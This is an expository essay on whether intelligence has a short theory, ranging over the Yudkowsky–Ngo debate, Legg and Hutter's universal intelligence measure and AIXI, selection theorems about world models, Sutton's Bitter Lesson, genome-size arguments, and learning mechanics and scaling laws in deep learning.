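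Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a large language model may have no complete short description, because the machinery behind one behaviour might occur in a thousand different places inside it. They compare such a model to a burning log. Chemists understand fire even though nobody can predict which ember will fly off first. Their claim is therefore about intelligence in general, and any particular mind could still be too messy to describe briefly. They also cite IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess but surpassed humans at it, as an AI whose workings people fully understand because engineers wrote its code by hand.

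### The common structure of good plans

In September 2021, while debating AI with Ngo in an online chat that Soares moderated, Yudkowsky made the more specific claim that effective planning has the same structure in every domain. A planner has a set of possible actions, a way of predicting their results and a way of scoring those results, and it searches for actions whose results score highly. This description fits a cat stalking a mouse, an engineer designing a bridge and a mathematician looking for the steps of a proof.

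If that is right, skill in one domain should often bring skill in others. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that learns to drive red cars. It will also be able to drive blue cars, even if it never saw one in training, because the two tasks have too much in common for it to learn only one. He thought the same holds, less obviously, for tasks such as proving theorems and manipulating people. He claimed only that current methods would tend not to produce a narrow AI, not that one was impossible.

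He and Soares also tried to say what makes a plan effective. Suppose one part of a plan is to trade five oranges for two apples, and another is to trade the two apples for four oranges. The plan loses an orange for no gain, and anyone who kept making those trades would run out of fruit. If a person's trades never form a losing cycle, one can assign each good a value such that the person always trades for something worth at least as much. Mathematicians have proved similar results for choices with uncertain outcomes, where consistent choosers act as though they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. This sum is called expected utility, and the standard theory of the rational agent is based on it.

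Yudkowsky does not think that people or cats do this arithmetic. He compared a mind to someone working through a long calculation. No part of the person's brain can check each step against every number, but if every step is sound, the result is a truth about numbers. In the same way, the small parts of a mind can each be roughly consistent with the others, so the whole approximates an ideal that none of them represents. He told Ngo that the brain is large but the idea that explains why it works is much smaller.

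Ngo replied that Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on one big abstraction. He also suggested that people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that they do, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that anything that could see could also hear. Ngo's evidence included GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which could do many reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he added that researchers had met several of AI's "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary.

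Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as a mixture of many memorised, shallow patterns, and suspected that larger versions would not become generally intelligent. He also saw it as evidence against Hanson's expectation that AI would need separate training for each domain. GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than Yudkowsky himself had predicted. Language models have since improved greatly, which fits the idea that abilities develop together. But developers have also changed how they train the models, for example by rewarding correct solutions to whole problems, so the improvement does not show whether the models have learned a common structure or a much larger stock of patterns.

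Ngo asked what the theory predicts. He suggested that its successes in economics might count in its favour, and Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Yudkowsky also said that he could not convey the idea without exercises, which he did not know how to set, and this makes the theory difficult to assess. A reader of the debate offered a prediction about bacteria that is easier to test. A bacterium needs several resources, such as amino acids, fats and molecules that carry energy, and it can convert some of these into others. The theory predicts that it will avoid converting them in a circle that only wastes energy, like the trader with the oranges. The reader had not seen any experiments that checked this. Natural selection should also remove such waste, so a positive result would show that simple organisms avoid waste, but it would take more evidence to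 show that minds have a common structure.

### A measure of intelligence across all environments

A different group of researchers started from a precise definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

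Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. An agent is any rule that takes what has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A program and a person pressing buttons both count as agents.

An environment, μ, is whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best agent always guesses one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward can never exceed 1.

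V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter limit this total because an agent's success can depend on when one measures it. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round during 80 rounds of exploration and 1.0 per round after that. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has 900 and the second 936. With a fixed limit on the total, each environment has its own built-in balance between early and late rewards, so the formula needs no extra number to set it.

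K(μ) is the description length of the environment in bits. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is an intelligence test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. People consider 10 the intelligent answer because it comes from a simpler rule.

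Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 20 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and about one in a million. An agent that earns 0.5 in each of the two simplest and nothing in the third scores about 0.078. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the third and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.000001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a crude learner that only keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, because such a learner can find something to exploit in almost every environment.

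Better learners rank higher on Legg and Hutter's measure. They give the example of a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward each round. Climbing brings none, but sliding down in the next round brings sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, except when it moves at random, while an agent that looks two rounds ahead climbs. The measure therefore ranks simple agents in the order most people would expect. It may rank humans less favourably because their brains are specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter admit that some learning programs might score closer to people than expected.

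*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure description length. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. In a language designed to describe the rules of chess in only 3 bits, chess would have a weight of 1/8, and Deep Blue would look very intelligent. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple languages, and expect the choice to make little difference to very capable agents, but they say that nobody has found an elegant solution. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised a similar problem about any single scale. Legg and Hutter's weights are based on a principle, but the choice of language still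 makes them partly arbitrary.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can calculate description lengths in general. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run forever without anyone being able to prove that they do. Legg and Hutter reply that they were defining intelligence, not designing a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, and the definition is a good one even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on turning the definition into a usable test. They had to settle for an estimate because the measure is computable only in the limit, as the amount of computation grows.

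### AIXI and the problem of unlimited computation

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from it. AIXI considers every computable environment that is consistent with what has happened so far, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then works through all the possible future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For a task that lasts m rounds, Hutter's formula for the action in round k is:

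aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. At the far right, q runs over all programs that would produce exactly those observations and rewards if the agent took those actions, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The last sum is the total weight of all the programs that fit a given course of events. The square bracket contains the reward from now until the end. The alternating "max" and sum signs deal with the future one round at a time. AIXI assumes that it will choose its later actions well, which gives the "max" terms, and it adds up the environment's possible responses according to their weight. The "arg max" at the front picks the action that comes out best.

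Suppose one round remains and AIXI can press button A or button B. Only two programs fit the past. One is 10 bits long, and under it A pays 1 coin and B pays nothing. The other is 12 bits long, and under it A pays nothing and B pays 3 coins. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI acts as if that program had an 80 per cent chance of being true. Button A is then worth 0.8 coins on average and button B 0.6, so AIXI presses A.

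Hutter proved that AIXI comes to perform as well as possible in every environment where a general agent can do so. Some environments don't meet this condition. For example, if an environment begins with two identical doors, and one leads to a room with no rewards and no way out, no agent without prior information can be sure of doing well.

AIXI is a compact theory of ideal reasoning, since its short formula determines an action for every possible history. But no computer can run it. Even if someone could supply the description lengths, searching through the possible futures would be infeasible. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible responses in each round, the next 20 rounds could go in 10^40 ways.

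When Ngo set out his doubts in 2018, he excluded AIXI, calling it a brute-force approach. He said he did so for the same reason that he did not count physics as a simple yet powerful description of biology. The laws of physics hold in every liver cell, but nobody can work out what a liver does from those laws alone. AIXI likewise leaves out the difficult part of intelligence, which is getting good answers with limited time and memory.

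Defenders of the theory reply that computable approximations can share its strengths. Yudkowsky compared ideal reasoning to the Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine that no one has built but whose efficiency no real engine can exceed. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it takes in into work, and engineers use this limit to see how much they could improve an engine. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on formal theories of learning agents, gave an example from AI. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each situation, and mathematicians have proved that these estimates approach the right values under certain conditions. Deep Q-learning, a method adapted from Q-learning, replaces the table with a neural network.

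The two examples support the reply to different degrees. Engineers can calculate the Carnot limit from two temperatures, but nobody can compute AIXI's score, so AIXI gives no comparable measure of how far a real system is from the ideal. Deep Q-learning kept the idea behind Q-learning but lost the general proof, and engineers had to add practical tricks to make it work. If an approximation of AIXI needs only a few such tricks, AIXI is a good start on a theory of real intelligence. If it needs thousands, the ideal is still compact, but a mind on a real computer works because of the special solutions that Minsky and Lenat described.

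### Kosoy's argument with Ngo

Kosoy had made a more general argument in the comments beneath Ngo's 2018 essay. She called Occam's razor a fundamental principle of reason and argued that anyone who accepts it should expect intelligence to have a mathematical theory. Ngo replied that intelligence allows people to understand physics, but that this does not make intelligence itself simple or fundamental. He compared it to mathematics, which allows people to analyse tic-tac-toe but is much more complex than the game. He admitted that she would probably find this unsatisfactory.

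His reply shows that a tool isn't necessarily simple just because people use it on simple things. Occam's razor also can't guarantee that a short hypothesis will fit the data, because it is a rule for choosing among hypotheses that do. But Ngo's example doesn't show that intelligence is complicated. Standard mathematics is complex, yet all of it follows from a short list of axioms, and Kosoy could say that intelligence likewise has fairly simple foundations.

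They also disagreed about how much a theory would help. Ngo thought it might resemble the theory of evolution, which doesn't help anyone build a better bird. He expected it to yield conclusions of little use for safety, such as that agents with more computing power do better in new environments. Kosoy answered that birds are a bad example because they already exist and are badly designed, whereas engineers make cars from scratch and rely on mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics. She also pointed to cryptography, which people practiced for thousands of years with almost no theory. Someone in the 1930s might well have thought the subject too messy to have one, but cryptographers can now show that many different codes are secure as long as a small number of mathematical conjectures are true.

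Cryptographers, however, choose codes they can analyse, whereas companies that train large neural networks do not choose what the networks learn. Kosoy's comparison is therefore better evidence that people could build an intelligent system with a good theory behind it than that existing systems have such a theory. Ngo's comparison with birds fits existing systems better.

Ngo also observed that most human reasoning links vague concepts and recognises useful patterns, and that nobody knows how to formalise it. Kosoy replied that an algorithm can have a complete mathematical theory without containing any description of that theory, so a person's thoughts need not seem mathematical to that person. Ngo agreed, but held that the failure to formalise ordinary reasoning is still some evidence against a theory of intelligence.

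### What a capable agent must contain

AIXI defines one ideal agent. A different kind of result, which some researchers call a selection theorem, starts from what an agent can do and derives something it must have inside it. Such theorems are good candidates for parts of a compact theory because they apply to both brains and computer programs.

One of these principles concerns cause and effect. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of how its data came about. A causal model says what would happen if someone intervened. A falling barometer and a coming storm go together, so someone who only wants to predict storms can rely on the barometer. But if a child turns the needle by hand, only a person who knows that the barometer does not cause storms will keep making good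 decisions. "Robustly" here means that the agent continues to do well across a large range of such changes. The result holds regardless of how the agent learned or is built.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without any internal representation of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent without such a representation could be general. They considered agents that pursue goals over many steps.

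They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state. The agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The agent's goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the tool", or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its failure rate. If the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

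Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how such an agent acts under different goals can work out the environment's probabilities from its actions alone. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate of that probability is within about 0.075 of the true value. With goals of 10,001 steps, it is within about 0.0075. At that length, the estimate is still within about 0.022 if the failure rate is 0.9, so even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model to handle long goals.

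The proof works by giving the agent choices. In a simple example, a robot stands beside a lever that opens a door on some fraction of pulls. Someone asks it to make the door open either at most 30 times in the next 100 pulls or more than 30 times, and its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. A capable robot chooses the likelier one. The person then repeats the question with 31, 32 and so on. If the robot changes its choice at around 70, it is acting as though the door opens on about 70 per cent of pulls. Doing this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment without anyone looking inside the robot.

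An agent that pursues only immediate goals is an exception. To open a door at once, it needs to know which of two levers is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a useful model from the behaviour of such an agent, even if it always makes the best choice. The bound is also weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the bound for an agent with goals of 101 steps and a failure rate of 0.1 guarantees an estimate only to within about 0.005, almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be quite capable and know almost nothing about unlikely events.

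Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on trained agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. It still recovered accurate models, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. That makes the result more credible outside its formal setting, but real environments are rarely finite, unchanging and fully visible. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), a later paper on selection theorems, deals with robust decisions under uncertainty.

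The theorem does not specify how an agent stores its model. One could draw a map of a city by asking a taxi driver for the best route between every pair of streets, whether the driver had a map in mind or only remembered thousands of separate routes. An enormous table that listed a good action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and so would a collection of heuristics that worked well enough. Experiments that look inside trained networks can help distinguish these possibilities.

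The theorem also does not imply that the model is short. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities, and an agent that pursues goals with many steps has to reflect nearly all the common ones. It can store them compactly only if the environment has regularities. It takes one sentence to state that a general agent must have a model, but the model's contents come from the world, which is roughly what Lenat and Feigenbaum said about knowledge.

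## The view that the learning process is simple and what it learns is not

The procedure that builds an agent's model of the world may be short even if the model is enormous. Many machine learning researchers hold a view like this. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that could use more and more computing power had beaten, by a large margin, methods that relied on knowledge researchers had built in.

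In 1997, a machine that searched through huge numbers of chess moves beat the world champion, succeeding where researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, programs with hand-written knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more calculation. Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computing. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but it complicates a program and makes it harder to improve with extra computing, while search and learning keep improving as computing grows.

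Some successful systems did rely on built-in human knowledge. The engineers of the 1997 chess machine wrote by hand the rules it used to judge positions. Sutton himself grants that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, in which a network applies the same small detector to every part of an image. Still, these ideas are tiny compared with what the networks learn.

Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", because they reflect a complex world. He advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only the methods that can find such things. His history supports this advice better than it supports the claim about contents. People have failed to write a mind's contents by hand, which shows that they are bad at it, but a trained network might still contain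 a simple account of space that nobody has thought of.

### Why the contents might resist summary

Timothy Lillicrap, a researcher at DeepMind, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording defend the claim about contents more fully in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They teach such code to students, who understand it. The trained network has millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect every one of them, nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

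Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. They know of no such list for Go. They estimate that Go has about 10^1600 reasonably probable games, from 100 choices at each of 800 moves, so a rule that halved the number would barely help, because getting down to a single game would take more than 5,000 halvings. They also believe that the rules of good Go play are heavy-tailed, which means that however many rules a player knows, the rest still contain a lot of useful information. People can recognise objects as well as play Go, so they expect a system with human breadth to be even harder to summarise than a Go program.

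However, the number of possible games is a poor guide to the length of a good strategy. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The number of possible games is unlimited, but a rule of a few lines gives perfect play for any number of piles of any size.

Lillicrap and Kording make a better argument, using balloons as an example. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. Nobody could derive these facts from one another or from general principles. People know about roughly 30,000 categories of object, each with its own odd facts, and the brain has to learn these from the world. If the facts can't be summarized briefly, a mind that uses them can't be either.

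Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description like the one in physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without mentioning single molecules. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the molecules of a gas are interchangeable and soon forget their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of events since birth. They conclude that no compact model of the brain's computation could do the brain's work in domains where the world has no compact description. This seems right, but it concerns a model that could replace the brain. A theory that predicted how fast people forget, or which mistakes they make, would not have to include what people know about particular objects. Lillicrap and Kording accept that such simplified models may be useful, and recommend that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

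### What the genome can hold

The brain seems to show the same contrast between a short recipe and a long result. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of their roughly 3 billion positions. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the differences come to 250 million bits. Nielsen assumed for the sake of argument that half of them concern the brain, which gives 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. He put the brain's wiring at 70 quadrillion bits, over 500 million times as many, by allowing ten numbers for each of some 100 trillion connections.

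Nielsen compares humans with chimpanzees because he guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in what sets people apart. He admits that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key may lie in what the two species share. His main result holds either way, because the whole human genome is also far too small to list the brain's connections.

The remaining detail must therefore come from somewhere else, but not necessarily from learning. Some of the wiring may be accidental, so that a brain would work just as well with different details. Simple rules of growth can also produce intricate patterns without any learning, much as a few lines of code can print millions of digits of π. The genome shows that the recipe for a brain is short compared with the brain, but we need other evidence to show that the recipe is mainly a learning algorithm.

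The recipe is also too long for many purposes. At 40 characters a line, 125 million bits would fill about 390,000 lines of code. Nielsen thinks much of this could be minor adjustment, so his estimate allows for a wide range of lengths. He says he is biased towards a simple algorithm, mainly because optimism makes researchers try things, but he doubts that anyone will find a program for intelligence of a thousand lines or fewer.

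### Two readings of the brain's success

Sur and colleagues rewired ferrets so that signals from the eyes shaped a brain region that normally handles sound. This is some of the most direct evidence that the brain's recipe is a learning algorithm. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, adds that people can learn to take in information meant for one sense through another, and that the brain reuses regions whose usual sense is lost.

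Yudkowsky remarked that humans are not fully general, since otherwise they would be as good at programming as at throwing. Pope, an alignment researcher, replied that evolution gave people a learning process biased towards abilities that helped their ancestors, not the abilities themselves. He compared this to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Engineers invented it for language, but with almost no changes it can also learn to recognise images, process sound and play games. In his view, "powerful cognition mostly comes from simple learning processes applied to complex data". People who meet something unfamiliar can change the data they learn from by reading a book or running an experiment.

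Pope believes that engineers already have the right kind of learning process. He lists about ten alternatives that researchers have tried, such as networks that edit their own weights and automated searches for better update rules, and says that most don't work very well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, disagrees. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack, and that companies make up for this with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

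Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and runs on about 100 million similar units. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he points out that one brain design was enough for everything from farming to rockets. A person steering an unfamiliar kind of remote-controlled robot gets better within hours, without a redesigned brain. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn new work the same way.

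The obvious objection is that companies would have found such an algorithm by now, given how much they have spent on looking for better AI. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go unnoticed. People took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others offered an elegant framework. He concedes, though, that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. His claim that the algorithm is simple also has to rest on indirect evidence, such as the uniform look of the cortex and the size of the genome. He acknowledges that there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and that none has led to a simulation that can do what a cortex does.

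He also guesses, more boldly, that a computer with a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, and that going from the first impressive results to superhuman AI might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. The first guess depends largely on his opinions about what the brain computes and how, so one could accept that the brain has a fairly simple learning algorithm and still think it needs far more computing power. The second rests mainly on his belief in the simple core itself.

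### What evolution supplies

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected to all these arguments in 2019. He argued that the genome lays down much of animal behaviour in the brain's initial wiring, so most of it does not come from clever learning. A foal can walk within hours of birth, before it has had time to learn much. If people learn quickly, it may be partly because their brains start with a structure that evolution fitted to the world over hundreds of millions of years.

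Psychologists have long argued about how much of the mind comes from a simple learning process. One view, called "evolved modularity" in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, also by Byrnes, is that the brain has separate innate algorithms for language, physical objects, social relations and so on. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), by Jacob Cannell, argues instead that a single powerful algorithm learns all these subjects within a lifetime. It traces this idea to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple and uniform architecture.

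Byrnes applies each view to a different part of the brain. He thinks that the cortex and several other large regions mostly learn, and that the older, smaller hypothalamus and brainstem contain many special devices that the genes specify. These devices direct what the learning part seeks and avoids. Some things are too dangerous to learn by trial and error. An animal that settles in the wrong spot may freeze, drown or meet a predator, so evolution would favor animals that find good spots attractive from the start.

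The devices can be crude. People seem to be born with a face detector in the brainstem that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. A mouse has a detector for approaching birds that responds to any dark blob growing larger in the upper part of its view. Byrnes estimates that a full description of what the human brain innately rewards would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal version of computer code. Cannell thought this estimate reasonable.

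If they are right, innate structure makes the recipe longer, but not comparable in length to what a person learns. Still, a list of thousands of specific drives is more like an anatomy textbook than a physical law. Zador's objection also remains serious for Cannell's side if the learning regions start with a great deal of useful structure. The uniform appearance of the cortex can't rule that out, because two circuits may look alike under a microscope and differ in ways that matter.

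### A short recipe for a long list of weights

Networks allow a more exact version of the genome argument, because engineers know everything that goes into them. A small language model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 gigabytes. If the code that lays out and trains the network takes up 100 kilobytes, the code is 160,000 times smaller than the weights. The only other ingredients are the data and a random seed, a single number from which the computer generates all the starting weights. Anyone who runs the same code on the same data with the same seed gets the same weights, as long as the chips round numbers the same way and add them in the same order.

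The description length of the weights, for someone who already has the data, is therefore tiny. In symbols,

K(W | D) ≤ ℓ(code) + ℓ(seed) + c

where W stands for the weights, D for the data, and ℓ for length in bits. The constant c covers the programming language and the standard software that the code relies on, which play the part that the living cell plays for the genome.

The recipe is not a useful summary of the weights for someone who doesn't have the data. Companies train large models on trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. One trillion tokens, at two bytes each, take up 2,000 gigabytes, or 125 times as much as the weights. The inequality does show that the code and seed can account for very little of the weights' complexity, so the rest must come from the data. If the data were simple, such as a long series of multiplications printed by a ten-line program, the weights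 would also have a short description, however complicated they looked.

A short training recipe also doesn't explain the model it produces. The code, seed and data fully determine whether the finished model will give dangerous medical advice, but the only known way to find out from them is to run the training, which may take many chips several weeks, and then test the model. Wolfram's irreducible computations also have to be run to learn their results.

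*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives more examples of shorter descriptions that bring no insight. A zip program shrinks a text by exploiting its repetitions, and a clerk could copy Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into shorthand while knowing nothing about planets. Jean Nicod's single axiom can replace several axioms of elementary logic, but it is much harder to understand than the longer list. A short description brings insight when it captures structure that lets people answer new questions, as Kepler's laws did for Brahe's data.

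Lillicrap and Kording nevertheless consider the recipe a real form of understanding, because engineers can change it to build networks for other problems. They argue that someone who was given a trained network, but had no idea how the training worked, could use it for the one task it already does and little else. This is a fair point about engineering, but an engineer who changes the recipe still usually has to train the new network to find out what it will do.

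Researchers have been in this position since at least 2015, when *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* noted that they had complete access to an artificial network's wiring and training history, but called the theory of deep learning "still in its infancy".

### Learning mechanics

If a theory could predict the outcome of training from the recipe without running the training in full, the recipe would come much closer to being an explanation. Simon and colleagues think a mechanics of learning with this aim is emerging. They give five lines of evidence for it and compare each with a tool that physicists use.

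| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases that people can solve exactly | Networks that only multiply and add | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits in which large systems become simple | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws | Boyle's law |
| Separate effects of each training setting | Learning rates that carry over between widths | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow will be turbulent |
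| Behaviour common to many systems | Different designs that perform equally well | Different materials that behave alike near a critical point |

A network that only multiplies and adds can't learn complicated functions, but the way it learns is instructive. The simplest example passes its input through two weights in turn, so what matters is their product, u. If the data call for a product s, and the two weights start out equal and small, then u grows according to

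du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first, speeds up, and then levels off at s. Suppose the data contain one pattern of strength 3 and another of strength 1, the network has a separate pair of weights for each, and u starts at 0.001 for both. The network has half learned the strong pattern after about 1.3 units of time and the weak one after about 3.5. It learns the main regularity before the finer ones without being programmed to do so.

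Ordinary networks behave similarly and often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. It may help to explain why a network with billions of weights usually works on new cases, even though it could in principle memorise its data. It is also a reason to expect the contents of a network to be no more complicated than they have to be. But Simon and colleagues admit that researchers have described the bias precisely only in very specific settings. Nobody knows whether networks in general are biased toward functions with a short description, a small circuit, small weights or something else.

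In the limit of infinite width, theorists can study a network's neurons as a population. They found two kinds of behaviour, depending on how the network scales its output. In the "lazy" kind, the weights barely move and the internal representations stay almost as they were at the random start, yet the tiny changes add up to a good fit. In the "rich" kind, the weights move substantially and the representations adapt to the data. The lazy kind is easy to solve mathematically, but it can be the wrong model of real systems because it leaves out the learning of new representations, which is a large part of why people use deep networks.

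Researchers observed some regularities in training before anyone could derive them. One concerns the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Along a direction with curvature above 2 divided by the learning rate (40 for a learning rate of 0.05), each step of gradient descent overshoots by more than the last. In experiments where the network sees all its data at each step, the largest curvature rises during training until it gets close to this boundary, then stays there. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising, but for realistic networks they can't yet explain why it rises.

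The clearest practical use of this research is in choosing the learning rate. Suppose a network's output is the sum of n weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. One step of gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times the error, so the output changes by n times that amount. With 100 weights and a learning rate of 0.01, one step removes the error exactly. With 10,000 weights, the same learning rate moves the output 100 times as far as needed. A learning rate of 1/n removes the error in one step in both cases.

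The many layers of a real network need different corrections, and a set of rules called the maximal update parameterization supplies them. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, researchers trained transformers of different widths on text from Wikipedia. With the standard settings, the best learning rate fell as the networks grew wider. With the new rules it hardly changed, so theory and experiments on a small model can predict a good learning rate for a large, expensive one. But the theory strictly holds only as width grows without limit, and it doesn't fully account for how well the method works at the widths companies use.

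Neural scaling laws concern how well the network performs at the end. The test loss, which is the loss on data the network did not train on, falls along a smooth curve as researchers add data, computing or weights. Approximately,

L = A · N^(−α)

where N is the amount of one of these resources and A and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.1. Ten times as much of the resource then cuts the loss by about 21 per cent, and halving it takes 1,024 times as much. Companies use such curves to decide how to spend their computing budget before a large training run.

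No one can yet reliably calculate α in advance from the data and the design of a realistic network, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. They call this calculation a decisive test for any theory of scaling and report some recent progress on it. They also say that most summary statistics of a network do not seem to follow any simple law, that there is no unified theory of networks nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs, and that it is unclear why some update rules train language models better than others.

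Simon and colleagues also reply to sceptics who say that decades of work should already have produced a theory. They argue that deep learning's practical success is recent, and that researchers now have working systems to measure and colleagues from physics, neuroscience and other fields. Others object that solvable networks are very primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time, but they point to useful theories of single parts, such as the one for learning rates. To critics who say the field needs a theory of data, they reply that it needs both, because a theory of learning has to describe the structure that the network finds in its data.

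Anyone who gives that last reply has to accept much of Lillicrap and Kording's argument. If natural text and images had no compact description, a theory that had to include their structure could not be compact either. Simon and colleagues hope that a few statistics will be enough, since many languages, for example, share the same rule for how often the most common words occur. Different networks also sometimes learn similar representations, which would be easier to explain if they were responding to simple features of the data.

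### A simple law on top of many skills

Simon and colleagues think the smoothness of scaling laws suggests a simple explanation that no one has found yet. But the smoothness could also come from many unrelated parts. Eric Michaud, one of those colleagues, had proposed a model of this kind with others in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that what a network can learn comes in separate pieces, or "quanta", each of which the network either has or lacks. One quantum might be the ability to continue a numbered list, and another might be a fact about a particular city. Predicting the data requires some quanta far more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.

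Suppose the most common quantum is needed for 1/2 of all predictions, the next for 1/6, the next for 1/12, and the k-th for 1/(k(k + 1)). These fractions add up to 1. A network with only the first quantum fails on half of the predictions, one with the 9 most common fails on a tenth, and one with the 99 most common fails on a hundredth. A network with the n most common quanta fails on 1/(n + 1) of them, which for large n is a power law with an exponent of 1. If the frequencies fall off more slowly, in proportion to k^(−1.1), the exponent is 0.1.

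Michaud and colleagues trained a network on an artificial set of many small tasks. It learned each task suddenly, at its own time, while the average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly. They also found that as language models got larger, they suddenly became much better at predicting particular words in some sentences, while in others the improvement was gradual.

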